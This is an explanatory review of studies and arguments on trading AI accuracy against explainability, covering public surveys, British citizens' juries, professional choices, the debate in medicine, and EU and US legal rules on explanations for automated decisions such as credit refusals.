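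*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers first asked how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, even if the AI was accurate. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. In an earlier American sample, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. People cared more about understanding the decisions when the stakes were high and when the AI was handing out something scarce.

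The team then ran two studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, in which people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high.

High stakes made people value explanations more, but also made them readier to give explanations up for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues call these attitudes capricious, but they are consistent if high stakes make people value both explanations and accuracy more, and the increase is larger for accuracy.

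The preference for accuracy was also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Judging by the test statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so a large minority probably leaned the other way. The slider's extremes are unrealistic, since nobody would deploy an AI that is not at all accurate. People might answer differently if the choice were between 86% accuracy with no reasons and 84% with good ones. The team defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which it accepts may have made accuracy more attractive.

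van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people a more realistic choice and much more time. In February 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems. One explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one explained itself partly and matched the expert, and one gave no explanation but beat the expert.

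| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. Some compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order the balls came out in. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job, and they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge the result.

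The juries didn't consider loans. A refused loan is probably more like a rejected job application than a stroke diagnosis, because the applicant can act on the reasons and try again.

Only 36 people voted, and the two juries voted differently on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the partial explanation, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. On health, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who spoke for the people the decisions affect. On the other two subjects, they heard from people who would use the systems.

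van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law shouldn't promise everyone an explanation in all circumstances, and that the rules should vary by field. The votes support this, but choosing accuracy in a forced choice doesn't mean that people have no interest in reasons. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors still thought it very or fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation.

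### What professionals choose

Doctors seem keener on explanations than the jurors were. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. Van der Veer's team suggests that doctors want explanations partly because they have to answer for the decision.

In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer to choose a model for estimating the cost of a new design. Each expert chose in 16 different situations. The experts knew how accurate each model had been on the company's own data, and rated how explainable they found each one.

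| Model | Error | Explainability (out of 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

The experts chose a less accurate model in about three quarters of cases. The most popular model had an error 25% larger than that of the most accurate one, but the experts found it nearly as easy to explain as the simplest. If the researchers had offered only the simplest and the most accurate models, the results might have been quite different.

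Hammann and Wouters expected explanations to matter more under task uncertainty, when people lack some of the information they need and so want to question the model. The results mostly supported this. On a ten-point scale, the importance of explainability relative to accuracy rose by about 0.9 points when a car was 20% above its target cost instead of 5%, and by about the same when the project was at an early stage. It rose by 0.4 points when the project was unpredictable. The evidence that explainability mattered more for a whole car than for a component was weaker, and having an earlier version of the car to compare with made no clear difference.

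An early cost estimate usually starts a discussion about what to change, so it makes sense that the experts wanted to see which factors determined it. But they faced no consequences for a wrong estimate in the experiment, and most had little experience of machine learning. Their stated priorities also differed somewhat from their choices. Unpredictability raised the importance they gave to explanations but had no significant effect on which model they picked.

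For the preprint *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), 20 finance professionals ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The researchers used the rankings to start conversations and didn't analyse them statistically. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are prerequisites, that ease of understanding determines whether anyone adopts the system, and that cost and speed limit what is practical.

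Complying often requires an explanation, so it would be a mistake to read this as ranking explanation below compliance. One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that financial firms wouldn't get approval for a system without an explanation. By contrast, an interviewee in a market with weaker rules said regulators hardly asked how the model worked. Professionals therefore demand explanations partly because the law does, which makes their demand weak evidence that the law is right to require them.

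The interviews also show how a bank can meet that demand badly. One developer found that business staff couldn't understand SHAP plots, so he wrote descriptions of them by hand. Another interviewee's firm used language models to make the numbers easier to understand. A language model can explain the numbers fluently and still get the reasons wrong. A third interviewee stressed that people have to keep checking the output.

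### The argument in medicine

The strongest case against giving up accuracy for explanations comes from medicine. Early expert systems could justify their advice by pointing to medical knowledge. According to London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, this requires a model of what causes what in the field and principles for acting on it. Doctors often have neither. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because it worked. London argues that the same standard should apply to AI. If careful testing shows that an opaque tool is more accurate, a hospital that insists on a less accurate one because it can explain its advice will harm patients.

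Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that current explanation methods may not help a doctor decide about an individual patient. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray can mark part of a lung without showing what the network found there, and the doctor may assume it found whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, both on patients like those in the training data and on patients from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues, whose argument is summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, say that after-the-fact explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding".

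Defenders of explanation reply that patients need to be able to contest decisions. A tool may be right for 95% of patients in a trial, but a patient who thinks she is one of the other 5% needs grounds for saying so. In diagnosis, another test or a second doctor can often provide those grounds. Such grounds are harder to find when a hospital is deciding who gets a scarce treatment, because no later test will show that it chose wrongly.

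*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) reports that Babic and colleagues accept this distinction and would give up some accuracy for fair procedure when allocating resources. However, all but three of the British jurors chose the unexplained system for allocating kidneys. Contesting a decision also requires a faithful explanation, since a patient can't usefully challenge reasons the model didn't use. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

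Another reply is that a model tested on one hospital's scanners and patients may do worse on another's, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Nussberger and colleagues borrow legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism can be dangerous in combination with other drugs, and several AI systems in one hospital could also interact dangerously.

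Unlike aspirin, models change when developers update them. Fazelpour points out that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy and still add errors in the very cases where doctors had learned to rely on it. London's supporters can answer that hospitals should keep testing. Testing works well if mistakes come to light within days, but much less well if a model predicts survival over ten years.

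Explanations may also reveal errors that testing misses. Fazelpour cites a healthcare model that used patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. For Black patients, spending was a particularly unreliable guide to need. Testing the model against spending could have shown high accuracy and hidden the problem. But someone could have found this fault by asking what the developers had trained the model to predict, without understanding how it made its predictions. The example is a better argument for disclosing a model's target and data than for using a simpler model.

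Holding diagnostic tools to the same standard as drugs would also require more than a high score on stored scans. Regulators want to know whether patients who take a drug get better. The equivalent for a diagnostic tool is whether doctors who use it make better decisions.

### Model properties and values

Fazelpour objects to an assumption behind much of this debate, that a trade-off between two properties of a model is also a trade-off between two values. A model's accuracy is how well it predicts a recorded outcome, while a hospital using the model values good decisions about patients. The model's interpretability may be how few rules it has, while the hospital values safety, trust or the ability to contest a decision. Giving up one property for the other need not mean giving up the corresponding value.

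Making a model interpretable sometimes does nothing for trust. Fazelpour cites a case where people lost trust in predictions once they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. A developer who chose the tree to win trust would have lost both accuracy and trust.

The model is also usually only one part of a decision. Like the loan officer, a doctor may decide better with a less accurate model if its explanations help her catch more of its mistakes. Fazelpour raises this possibility in reply to London, arguing that London overlooks medical AI's main role, which is to support human experts in changing conditions.

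Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations. Fazelpour replies to such evidence that the failure of particular techniques doesn't make understanding worthless. That is fair, but a hospital has to buy a particular technique. If a system decides alone, such as one that automatically approves small loans, nobody is there to catch its mistakes, and the trade-off between properties becomes much closer to a trade-off between values.

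Fazelpour also identifies a conflict between precision and cooperation that the usual debate leaves out. Organisations sometimes keep a phrase such as "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about its meaning can still work together and use their discretion. Training a model forces the organisation to choose one exact definition. This precision makes the decision easier to audit but may reduce cooperation.

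This argument affects how much we can conclude from the surveys. In both the slider and the jury votes, people were asked to trade one property of a model for another without being told how good the final decisions would be once a doctor or recruiter had used the system. The quality of those decisions is probably what most of them cared about.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have limited companies' choice by requiring a minimum of explanation. The main European and American rules differ in who must receive the explanation and whether it must be readable, exact or both.

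| Rule | Who receives what | Readable? | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system get instructions, including its level of accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system get the means to interpret and override its output | Yes | Only by implication |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision get the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Only by implication |
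| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | People affected by an automated decision get the procedure and principles behind it | Yes | Yes |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, model reports | The EU's AI Office gets the developer's assessment of serious risks | For specialists | Yes |
| US Regulation B | Refused credit applicants get the principal reasons | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", although a complete account of a large model is unlikely to be concise. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but the article doesn't require anyone to show that a particular explanation reduces this tendency.

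Banks don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment was in force. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so it may formally apply earlier, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules class as high-risk.

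The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice found this right in Article 15 in its 2025 ruling in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Before that ruling, van der Veer and colleagues had written in 2021 that lawmakers had moved the right from the regulation's binding articles to a non-binding recital. Under the ruling, a company has to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so a merely plausible explanation is not enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

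The code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report describes the model and the serious risks the developer looked for, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It doesn't explain why the model gave a user a particular answer. The public sees at most a summary, so outsiders won't be able to use these reports to settle disputes like the one over GPT-6 Astra's looping.

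Regulation B is the most specific of these rules. A lender can't just tell a refused applicant that she scored 570 and needed 600. The notice has to be clear, and under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

The interpretation suggests one way to find the reasons, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and list the factors where she fell furthest behind. This is easy with a points table, but with a neural network the lender has to estimate the points using a method such as SHAP. The interpretation allows other methods, but the regulation makes no exception for accurate models, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused an applicant can't write her a lawful notice.
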